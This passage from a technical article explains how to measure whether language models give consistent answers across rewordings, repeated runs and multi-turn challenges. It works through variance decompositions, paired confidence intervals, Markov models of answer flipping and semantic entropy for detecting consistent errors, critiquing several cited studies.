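A simpler comparison works for the disagreement between two answers. If a question has chances p₁ and p₂ of a correct answer under two wordings, then

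disagreement across wordings − average disagreement between repeats = (p₁ − p₂)²

If answers to different wordings disagree 30% of the time and repeats of the same wording disagree 20% of the time, only the remaining 10 percentage points are due to wording. This calculation needs just two runs of each wording, and it also works for free-text answers if the tester has a reliable way to compare their meaning. However, the number of answers must match, so eight wordings need eight repeats.

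### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces random variation but may not eliminate it on a commercial service, because the server's batch size can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks with a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions about following directions, but for only 50% of college maths questions. It did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any of the maths questions.

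GPT-4o answered 88% of those maths questions correctly in at least one run and 44% correctly in every run. If each run had used a different paraphrase, a tester would have reported these figures as any-wording accuracy and strict accuracy, and the 44-point gap would have looked like sensitivity to wording. A study of strict accuracy therefore needs a control in which the model answers the original prompt as many times as there are wordings.

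Longer outputs were less stable, which would make sense if each token is another chance for a near-tie. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, the results were deterministic. This fits the batching explanation, though they could only speculate about the commercial services. The models they tested are old, so the 15-point figure may not apply to current ones.

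Even where temperature 0 gives identical output, it changes what the test measures, because it can turn a small change in probability into a complete reversal. Suppose a paraphrase lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.55 to 0.45. With ordinary sampling, the wording variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. If the model always gives its likeliest answer at temperature 0, it is right every time under one wording and wrong every time under the other, so the wording variance is 0.25, a hundred times as large.

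Wang's results also suggest that lowering the temperature changes the main source of variance but does little to reduce the total. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the variance came from run-to-run noise at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same. To learn what users will experience, a tester should use the same temperature as users and run each prompt more than once.

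### Brittlebench

The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench*, from a team mostly at Meta, applies the split to eight models and six multiple-choice benchmarks. Its brittleness score is the share of a model's total variance, summed across the benchmarks, that lies within questions. The score is roughly 50% for most of the open-weight models and over 25% for the two commercial ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

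These figures may overstate the effect of paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so the part they attribute to wording includes any run-to-run noise, and they describe it as an upper bound for this reason. They assume the noise is negligible because decoding was approximately deterministic. That assumption is weaker for the commercial services, where near-ties can change an answer even at temperature 0.

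The score also combines every type of change in the benchmark, from typos and padding to paraphrases. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, on average, under the most damaging change of each type. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
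| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Most models' scores drop far less with paraphrases than with typos, so paraphrases probably contribute much less than half of the variance. The table can't prove this, because some answers may change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, leaving the average score the same. A separate brittleness score for paraphrases would settle the question, but Romanou and colleagues don't publish one.

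GPT-5 is the exception, but it may not be especially sensitive to paraphrases. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points and adding a persona lowered it by 4.0, not much less than the 4.6 to 5.7 points for the three types of paraphrase. Almost any change to the text lowered its score, although padding at the start and end had little effect. The effect of paraphrases also varied widely between benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points.

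The brittleness score is a share of total variance, so it also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose two models each answer a tenth of the questions correctly under half the wordings and incorrectly under the other half. Regardless of wording, one model answers all the remaining questions correctly, and the other answers half of them correctly. The wording variance is 0.025 for both, but the total variance is 0.0475 for the stronger model and 0.25 for the weaker one. Their brittleness scores are therefore 53% and 10%, although rewording affects the same number of questions. The wording variance should be reported alongside the score.

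The same arithmetic affects the scores for whole benchmarks. On GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than half of the variance lies within questions. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that models have reached similar levels of competence. That is plausible for MMLU, but guessing could have the same effect on GPQA. If a model guesses at every question, all questions are equally hard for it, so every difference between its answers counts as brittleness.

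A single type of prompt change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.63 for added blank lines and between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases. With six models, 0.89 corresponds to two swaps between neighbours. Some models had similar scores on the original prompts, such as Llama 3.3 70B at 66.4% and Llama 3.1 70B at 64.7%, so small changes could easily reorder them.

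Romanou and colleagues also tested whether typos, deleted words and extra spaces affect Claude Opus 4.5 less when it writes out its reasoning. Reasoning reduced the average drop only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### Creative tasks

Running each prompt more times gives a better estimate of random variation. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and ran each one 100 times per model. They used a program to rate the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and also counted the ideas in each reply.

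| Source of variance | Average originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | about 11% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Anyone who uses only one model can ignore the differences between models. Prompts and their interaction with the model then account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality, but only about 31% of the remaining variance in the number of ideas. One run per prompt would therefore estimate average originality reasonably well, but the number of ideas poorly. This is partly because the originality score is already an average over all the ideas in a reply, sometimes more than 150, which cancels out much of the randomness.

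The 36.4% includes more than the effect of rewording, because five of the ten prompts change the request by adding a strategy, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet or asking it to avoid generic ideas. Haase and colleagues attribute the prompt effect mainly to these strategies. Originality stayed close to the baseline under the minor variations, which included a paraphrase and a version with typos. However, a small formatting rule forbidding titles and colons reduced the number of ideas and made more of them identical. These results all come from a single object, so the percentages may not apply to other creative requests.

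### Why equivalent prompts diverge

The variance split measures the effect of wording but doesn't explain it. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose an explanation based on what happens inside the model. A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the model calculates the probability of the next token from the last one. If two equivalent prompts have the hidden states h₀ and h₁ at some layer, then for a small difference

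log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here y is the next token and g is the gradient, which measures how steeply the log probability of y changes with the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most |g| × |h₁ − h₀|. If the gradient has length 0.01 and the hidden states are 70 apart, the limit is 0.7, which allows the token's probability to double.

The explanation depends on how that distance changes from layer to layer. In ResNet, an image classifier, pictures of the same class move closer together through most of the network. Liu and Chu expected a language model that handles paraphrases well to do the same with equivalent prompts, but in Llama 3.2 3B the distance between such prompts grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. Liu and Chu conclude that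 the model learns each wording separately instead of treating equivalent wordings as one request.

The limit correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, which suggests that it does reflect sensitivity to wording. But a high limit allows a large difference without guaranteeing one. The approximation also holds only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with ResNet is uneven too, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to the same length, while a distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling. Some of the growth may therefore come from longer vectors rather than diverging meanings.

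They also made the hidden states of two prompts identical at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell consistently. This is weaker support for their account than it seems, because this change should make the outputs more alike under almost any explanation. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the main tests varied the template around the question. The account is therefore still a hypothesis for large models and paraphrased questions.

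### Paired comparisons and confidence intervals

To compare two models, or one model before and after a change, a tester should give both the same questions in the same wordings. The variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance of the two models' scores on each question, Cov(A, B), is positive if both models tend to fail on the same questions. Much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. For N questions, the standard error of the average difference is √(Var(A − B)/N), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that average.

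Suppose two models answer 400 questions once each, with accuracies of 80% and 76%. Only the first model is right on 36 questions, only the second is right on 20, and they agree on the rest. The paired variance is

0.09 + 0.05 − 0.04² = 0.1384

The standard error is √(0.1384/400), or 1.9 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 7.6 points. A calculation that uses the same answers but ignores the pairing gives an interval from −1.7 to 9.7 points, which includes zero.

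Repeating the prompts narrows the interval further, because averaging reduces run-to-run noise. Wang estimates the smallest difference that would be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical models with an accuracy of about 50%:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 points |
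| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging work well together because each reduces a different part of the variance. Pairing cancels shared difficulty, and averaging over repeated prompts reduces the noise that remains. Wang found that this noise was usually the larger part of the paired variance across many benchmarks. The exceptions included low temperatures, where there is less noise to average out.

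Averaging over many runs can also make trivial differences statistically significant. With enough runs, a test can distinguish a model that has a 61% chance of answering each question correctly from one that has a 60% chance, but few users would notice the difference. The tester should decide before starting how large a difference matters.

Several answers to one question don't count as independent evidence. In the worked example, if a tester asks each question once in each of eight wordings and treats every answer as if it came from a separate question, the confidence interval is less than half as wide as it should be. The safe method is to average the answers to each question and then calculate the standard error across questions. This also applies to paired differences.

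### How many questions, wordings and runs

The best plan depends on what the tester wants to know. If each question has its own paraphrases, the variance of the average score is

difficulty/N + wording variance/(NV) + noise/(NVR)

This table uses the values from the worked example, 0.1225, 0.025 and 0.10, and a budget of 1,200 answers.

| Questions × wordings × runs | Standard error of average accuracy | What the plan can separate |
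|---|---|---|
| 1,200 × 1 × 1 | 1.4 points | Nothing |
| 400 × 3 × 1 | 2.0 points | Difficulty from everything else |
| 400 × 1 × 3 | 2.1 points | Noise from everything else |
| 100 × 4 × 3 | 3.7 points | All three parts |

If the goal is only to estimate average accuracy, new questions are the best use of the budget. When no more questions are available, a new wording is better than a repeat because it averages out both wording variance and noise. However, only the last plan can show whether wording matters, though it estimates the average less precisely.

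If an instruction shared by every question lowers the score on all of them together, adding questions doesn't average that effect out. The variance of the average score gains another term, the variance between instructions divided by the number of instructions, V. Suppose average accuracy has a standard deviation of two points from one instruction to the next. With 10,000 questions and one instruction, the standard error is 2.1 points, but a calculation that ignores the variation between instructions gives 0.5. Asking 1,000 questions with each of ten instructions takes the same number of answers and lowers the standard error to 1.3 points.

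Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual 95% intervals can be too narrow when LLM judges compare chatbot replies. The target value was the average over three judges and five wordings of their instructions. With one judge and one wording, the interval from 2,000 comparisons contained that average only 78% of the time. Coverage was better with 100 comparisons, because adding more only narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and wording.

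Messing also tested ways of allocating a fixed budget on MMLU. Asking each question three times in the same wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on a small pilot. That plan added questions until it used all 200, then added wordings. The added wordings eventually halved the error compared with using only one. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, and wording only 2.7%. This doesn't contradict Brittlebench's figure of one half, which is for single answers rather than an average over many.

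The 2.7% also depends on which wordings were included. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of its replies were cut off. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. A tester who sees one wording perform much worse than the others should read its replies before calculating any variance.

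A pilot with 50 questions, five wordings of each and five runs per wording takes 1,250 answers and gives rough values for all three parts. The main test needs repeated runs if the noise is large, but if it is close to zero, the tester can use more wordings instead. When the test covers a fixed set of questions that matters in itself, such as the 50 questions customers ask most often, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, so the tester can add wordings and runs rather than questions.

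## Measuring consistency over several turns

When a tester sends each wording of a question in a new conversation, the model answers each one without seeing the others. Within one conversation, the prompt at each turn contains all earlier messages, including the model's own answers. A model that has already written "Sydney" therefore responds to a different prompt from one that hasn't, even if the new question is identical.

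Agreement between answers means something different when a model can see its earlier answers, because it may repeat them. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of naming Canberra as Australia's capital under each of five wordings of the question. If each wording is asked in a separate conversation and the answers are independent, the model gets all five right 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. If all five are asked in one conversation and the model repeats its first answer, it gets all five right 80% of the time and all five wrong 20% of the time. Average accuracy is 80% in both cases, but repetition raises strict accuracy, which counts only trials where all five answers are right, from 33% to 80%.

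Five turns of one conversation are therefore not five trials of a question. To measure run-to-run noise, a tester has to repeat the whole conversation from the start. There are at least three different tests to run this way:

| Test | What the user does | What a reliable model does |
|---|---|---|
| Request in pieces | Gives the details over several turns | Reaches the answer it would give to the complete request |
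| Later rewording | Asks the same question again in new words | Gives the same correct answer |
| Challenge | Asks "Are you sure?" or objects without evidence | Keeps a right answer and corrects a wrong one if it can |

A later turn can give the model more of the request, reword the request without adding information, or put pressure on the model by challenging its answer. These test different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

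### The same request, all at once or in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later turns add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes. Until the user mentions the melting, three hours is a reasonable answer. With eight melting every hour, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The model should change its answer here, so a fair comparison uses the answer it gives once it has all the pieces.

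They compared three ways of giving the same request:

- the original instruction in one message
- all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list
- at most one piece per turn, usually with GPT-4o-mini playing the user

The list is a control for wording, because splitting an instruction also rewords it. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models and ran every request ten times in each form, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. These are the average scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100:

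| Task | Original | List | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, scores with the list averaged 95% of the original and scores with one piece per turn averaged 61%, so the new wording explains little of the drop. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. But having several turns doesn't always cause it. The same two models translated a document just as well when they received it two sentences at a time, probably because a new sentence doesn't affect the earlier translation, while a new fact about melting snowballs changes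 the whole answer.

The scoring favoured the split requests. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a right answer, so the model could make several attempts and could not lose credit for a right answer by changing it later. But the simulated user only supplied the next piece of the request, whereas a real user might have pointed out a wrong answer.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and Hayashi summarise the repeated conversations for each request with two measures:

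aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

They then average aptitude and unreliability over all the requests. Suppose ten conversations about one request score 10, 30, 50, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 100, with an average of 62. The usual rule for percentiles that fall between two scores puts the 90th percentile at 91, a tenth of the way from the ninth score to the tenth, and the 10th percentile at 28, nine-tenths of the way from the first score to the second. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, 91, and unreliability is the gap between the two percentiles, 63. A simpler rule that uses the ninth and first scores as the percentiles gives an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 80, so testers should state which rule they used.

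In the tests by Laban and Hayashi, splitting requests lowered aptitude by an average of 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that the models mainly become less reliable, not less able. The direction of this conclusion is convincing, but the measures exaggerate the contrast. In four of the six tasks, answers are either right, scoring 100, or wrong, scoring 0. With ten conversations, a request that succeeds two to eight times has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A drop from ten successes to eight therefore raises unreliability from 0 to 100 without changing aptitude, while a drop from eight to two changes neither measure. The number of successes out of ten should be reported with both measures to show these differences.

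Lowering the temperature didn't make GPT-4o reliable when requests were split over several turns. With complete requests, its unreliability fell from 17.8 at a temperature of 1 to 2.8 at 0. With split requests, it was still 29.7 when both GPT-4o and the simulated user ran at a temperature of 0. Laban and Hayashi suggest that one different token in an early turn can change how the rest of the conversation goes.

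They also suspect that models answer too soon and then build on their own wrong assumptions. In the maths and programming tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first tried in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and requests that get early answers may differ from the rest. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the request was split than when it was complete, which fits the idea that models keep parts of earlier attempts.

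The 15 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current models. Laban and Hayashi have published their code and the split instructions, so the test is fairly easy to repeat on a new model. Splitting another 100 instructions took them about three hours of manual work.

### The same question, reworded later

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked multiple-choice questions and followed each with five rewordings, written by GPT-4o, in the same conversation. They put "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" before each rewording. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the first turn and on the worst later turn.

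| Phrase before each rewording | Claude 3.5 Haiku, maths | GPT-4o, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Think again | 81.6 → 72.5 | 88.6 → 86.1 |
| Are you sure? | 81.2 → 71.5 | 88.8 → 86.3 |
| You are wrong | 80.4 → 50.0 | 89.5 → 84.1 |

He and colleagues conclude that even slight rewording can reduce accuracy over several turns. Their experiment can't show this, because every rewording came with a challenge. Claude lost about 10 points with the two milder phrases and 30 with "You are wrong", so the challenge clearly matters. The rewording may even have helped. They estimate that Gemini 1.5 Flash loses an average of 12.0 points on maths questions in the long run with challenges alone, and 4.0 points with challenges and rewordings. Restating the question may give the model another chance to work it out.

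To separate the two effects, a tester can save the conversation after the first answer and continue it in four ways:

| | Same wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | Repeat the question | Reword the question |
| Challenge | Challenge, then repeat | Challenge, then reword |

All four versions start from the same first answer. The top row shows the effect of rewording within a conversation, and the left column shows the effect of a challenge. Also sending the reworded question in a new conversation would show how much the earlier answer influences the later one. He et al. ran a test similar to the top-left version, repeating 500 maths questions nine times without a challenge. Gemini's accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, which suggests that pressure, rather than the number of turns, caused most of the loss.

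### Repeated challenges

They also sent only challenges for nine turns. On the maths questions, "You are wrong" lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 31.5% to 19.1% at its worst, and "Are you sure?" lowered it from 31.6% to 26.8%.

To describe these changes, He and colleagues use a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. The states here are "right" and "wrong". If h is the chance that a right answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and c is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, then

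next accuracy = (1 − h) × accuracy + c × (1 − accuracy)

With an accuracy of 80%, h = 10% and c = 20%, the next turn loses 8 points and gains 4, which leaves 76%. The turn after that leaves 73.2%. Accuracy stops falling when losses and gains are equal, at

long-run accuracy = c / (h + c)

or 67% in this example.

He and colleagues estimated h and c from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. After ten turns of "Think again", the prediction was 0.4 points off for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points off for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The predictions fit average accuracy well, but they don't show that every question has the same chance of changing. A model may change its answer repeatedly on a few questions and never on the others.

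The long-run figure can also lie far outside the range measured. For Gemini under "Are you sure?", it is 25.8%, but accuracy never fell below 36.4% in the ten turns tested. Few users would ask often enough for accuracy to fall to 25.8%.

The chain also explains why accuracy can rise without better reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy started at about 10% and rose by roughly 2 percentage points. When nine in ten answers are wrong, switching answers at random can correct more of them than it spoils.

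### Position-Weighted Consistency

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, used eight kinds of follow-up, including "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim to expertise and a suggestion of a specific wrong answer. They followed only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and scored how well it kept the right answer:

PWC = Σᵢ sᵢγⁱ, for i = 0 to n − 1

PWC stands for Position-Weighted Consistency, and n is the number of follow-ups. The score sᵢ is 1 if the answer at position i is right and 0 if it is wrong, with the first follow-up at position 0. The discount γ makes later follow-ups count less, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.45.

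Suppose a model faces four follow-ups and its answers are right, wrong, right and right. Its score is

1 + 0 + 0.45² + 0.45³ ≈ 1.29

A model that is right twice and then wrong twice scores 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, so it ranks higher despite giving fewer right answers. Li and colleagues chose a γ below one half, which makes each follow-up count for more than all the later ones combined, because they consider early changes more serious in fields such as medicine. This weighting suits users who are likely to stop after one "Are you sure?" better than users who act on the last answer of a long conversation.

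The highest possible score for eight follow-ups is 1.815. When the follow-ups varied within a conversation, GPT-4o scored 1.69 (93% of the maximum), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.51 (83%) and Gemini 1.5 Flash 1.25 (69%). Claude was the most accurate before any challenge, at 85% compared with 78% for GPT-4o, but it averaged 63% over the follow-ups, while GPT-4o averaged 71%.

The first two follow-ups account for 80% of the maximum score, so the score depends heavily on which messages come first. Li and colleagues describe the order as random, but the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 51% after the fifth follow-up to 23% after the sixth. That drop is hard to explain unless certain messages tended to appear in certain positions. Anyone who uses the measure should check that every message appears equally often in every position.

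### When changing the answer is right

The main objection to all these tests is that a model should sometimes change its answer. If it first names Sydney as Australia's capital and is then asked "Are you sure?", the best reply is "Canberra", but counting changed answers as faults penalizes this correction. PWC does not penalize such corrections because it excludes questions that the model first gets wrong, but it still gives a perfect score to a model that never changes any answer.

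The solution is to sort the results by whether the first answer was correct. The table shows results sorted this way for three hypothetical models. Each model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and is then challenged once.

| First answer, then final answer | Changeable | Stubborn | Discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 72 | 80 | 78 |
| Right, then wrong (harmful change) | 8 | 0 | 2 |
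| Wrong, then right (correction) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong, then the same wrong answer (wrongly kept) | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong, then another wrong answer | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Final accuracy | 77% | 80% | 88% |

The harmful-change rate is the share of right first answers that become wrong. The correction rate and the wrongly-kept rate are shares of the wrong first answers. For the changeable model, these rates are 8/80 = 10%, 5/20 = 25% and 12/20 = 60%. The stubborn model has a perfect PWC but corrects none of its wrong answers. Most users would want the discerning model, although its PWC is slightly lower.

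Some corrections are luck, since a model that drops a wrong answer to a four-option question and picks another at random will be right one time in three. The changeable model changed eight wrong answers and got five of them right, more than the two or three expected by chance, but eight cases are too few to prove much. Repeating the question without a challenge gives another baseline, because some answers change even when they aren't challenged.

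A challenge without evidence also can't show whether a model changes its answer when given good reason to. A fuller test follows some answers with a false claim and others with correct evidence. A good model rarely changes its answer in response to the false claims but often does in response to the evidence.

Calculating the rates requires an answer key. He and colleagues also used opinion questions, for which they counted the model's first answer as correct. The results for those questions measure how often the model changes its answer, but not whether the change is harmful.

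Separate rates for initially right and initially wrong answers are especially important when someone tries to make a model less likely to change its answers. Li and colleagues added to the conversation the model's confidence in each earlier answer, which raised GPT-4o's average accuracy over the follow-ups from 71.3% to 74.8%. Because they tracked only answers that started out right, it remains unclear whether the model also held on to more of its wrong answers.

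### Resetting a conversation

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, tried to recover the accuracy that models lose when a request arrives in pieces. Their system measures the model's uncertainty at each turn by calculating the entropy of the probabilities for every token and averaging it over the reply. A sharp rise from one turn to the next triggers a reset:

1. The model rewrites all the user's messages as a single prompt.
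2. A new copy of the model answers that prompt without seeing the old conversation.
3. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

Khalid and colleagues tested five models on five of the six tasks from Laban and Hayashi. They report that resetting raised average performance by 56.6% and lowered unreliability by 35.3%. GPT-4o's average score rose from 51.4 to 75.6, close to the 79.2 it reached with all the pieces in one message. A simpler remedy, repeating every earlier piece at each turn, had reached only 57.4.

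The fall in unreliability is hard to interpret because Khalid and colleagues ran each request three times but took the figures without resets from Laban and Hayashi, who ran each request ten times. Fewer runs make the gap between percentiles smaller. Under the percentile rule used above, a request with a 50% chance of success has an expected unreliability of about 98 with ten runs and 60 with three. That is a 39% drop with no change in the model, so the number of runs alone could produce a fall as large as the one Khalid and colleagues report.

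Average scores don't have this bias, but the gain for GPT-4o looks too large to come from resets alone. The system reset GPT-4o about once every 51 pieces, and a request had about six pieces, so only about one conversation in eight or nine would have included a reset. Even if every reset turned a complete failure into a success, the average would rise by about 12 points, half the reported gain. Unless reset rates varied widely between tasks, much of the improvement must come from other differences between the two teams' experiments.

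Khalid and colleagues also compared ways of timing the resets in their own tests of Llama 3.1 8B. When the task was to write commands for other software, timing resets by entropy raised the score by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for fixed intervals and 4.5 for random timing, and it used fewer resets than either. This comparison is fairer, but it used only 50 questions, so a difference of 4 points equals two questions. A convincing test would run the same requests with and without resets, using the same simulated user and the same number of runs.

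Resetting also has a drawback that doesn't show up in these tasks. The new prompt leaves out the model's earlier replies, so if a user asks for a shorter version of the second paragraph, the model may no longer have that paragraph.

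## Testing stable answers against the facts

A tester without an answer key can see whether a model's answers agree, but not whether they are right. When a question has one correct answer and the tester asks it in five wordings, there are three possible results:

| Kind of question | Five answers | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | Canberra, Canberra, Canberra, Canberra, Canberra | Agreement |
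| Constant error | Sydney, Sydney, Sydney, Sydney, Sydney | Agreement |
| Mixed | Canberra, Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Canberra | Conflict |

In the mixed case, at least two answers must be wrong, because three different cities can't all be the capital. The answers alone don't distinguish the other two cases from each other. Trying more wordings helps only if one produces a different city.

Agreement between answers to reworded prompts is some evidence that they are correct. Suppose a model is always right on 60 of 100 questions, always gives the same wrong answer on 10, and gives mixed answers on 30. Its answers agree on 70 questions and are right on 60 of those, or 86%. If half its answers to the mixed questions are wrong, asking every question once produces about 25 wrong answers. Checking for agreement would miss 10 of them (40%), because the model repeats those errors every time.

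A better model might always be right on 80 questions, make a constant error on 10 and give mixed answers on 10. It would make only 15 errors, but comparing answers would miss two-thirds of them. Comparing answers therefore detects a smaller share of errors as models improve, unless constant errors become rarer too.

### How often models are consistently wrong

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar pattern in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer at temperature 0, they sampled 15 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning according to a two-way entailment test. On SciQ, a set of science questions, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as model size increased, while other errors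 became much rarer.

Some of these errors would probably change if the question were reworded, since the test only repeated the same prompt. Fifteen samples can also miss a rare answer. A model with a 5% chance of giving a different answer each time will still give the same answer in all 15 samples 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

Faghih and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 give a rough upper limit on how often the model repeats the same wrong answer when a SimpleQA question is reworded. It answered 25% of the questions correctly under every wording, and the labels on its answers varied for about 39%. The remaining 36% or so were labelled "incorrect" under every wording or "not attempted" under every wording. The share with a constant wrong answer must be lower than 36%, because that figure includes refusals and questions that drew several different wrong answers.

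Models can also be wrong while claiming to be certain. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) asked 16 models to state their confidence in each answer. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On SimpleQA the gap was 78 percentage points, and models often claimed nearly 100% confidence in wrong answers. When they instead measured confidence by the agreement between repeated answers, the gap was still 39 points.

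### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy turns disagreement into a single number. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it to detect false answers in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). The calculation has four steps:

1. Ask the same question several times at a temperature above 0.
2. Group the answers by meaning, for example with two-way entailment.
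3. Calculate the share of answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares, with the same formula as for labels.

Suppose a model gives ten answers when asked what year Australia's parliament moved to Canberra. Six give 1927 in different wordings, such as "1927" and "It relocated there in 1927".

| Year given | Answers | Share p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
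| 1928 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| 1913 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| 1911 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |

The semantic entropy is 1.57 bits. If all ten answers were worded differently and the tester compared only the text, the entropy would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. If all ten gave the same year, right or wrong, the semantic entropy would be 0.

Researchers usually test such measures with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Tan and colleagues calculated it separately for the two kinds of error. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

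| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's hidden states added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of 0 because every sampled answer has the same meaning, so no right answer can score lower. If 90% of right answers also score 0, AUROC is 0.9/2 = 0.45. The other methods don't compare answers, so their lower scores are better evidence that self-consistent errors resemble knowledge inside the model.

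A second model helps because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Part of the benefit may come from using a stronger model. When Llama 3.1 70B checked answers from Qwen2.5 7B, its hidden states alone gave an AUROC of 0.874, and combining them with Qwen's gave 0.879.

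These classifiers need labelled answers for training. A tester without labels can still put the same questions to a model from another family and investigate every disagreement, though this misses misconceptions that both models share. To estimate how many constant errors remain, the tester has to check a random sample of unanimous answers. If 8 out of 100 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 4% to 15%.

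### What rewording adds to repeated sampling

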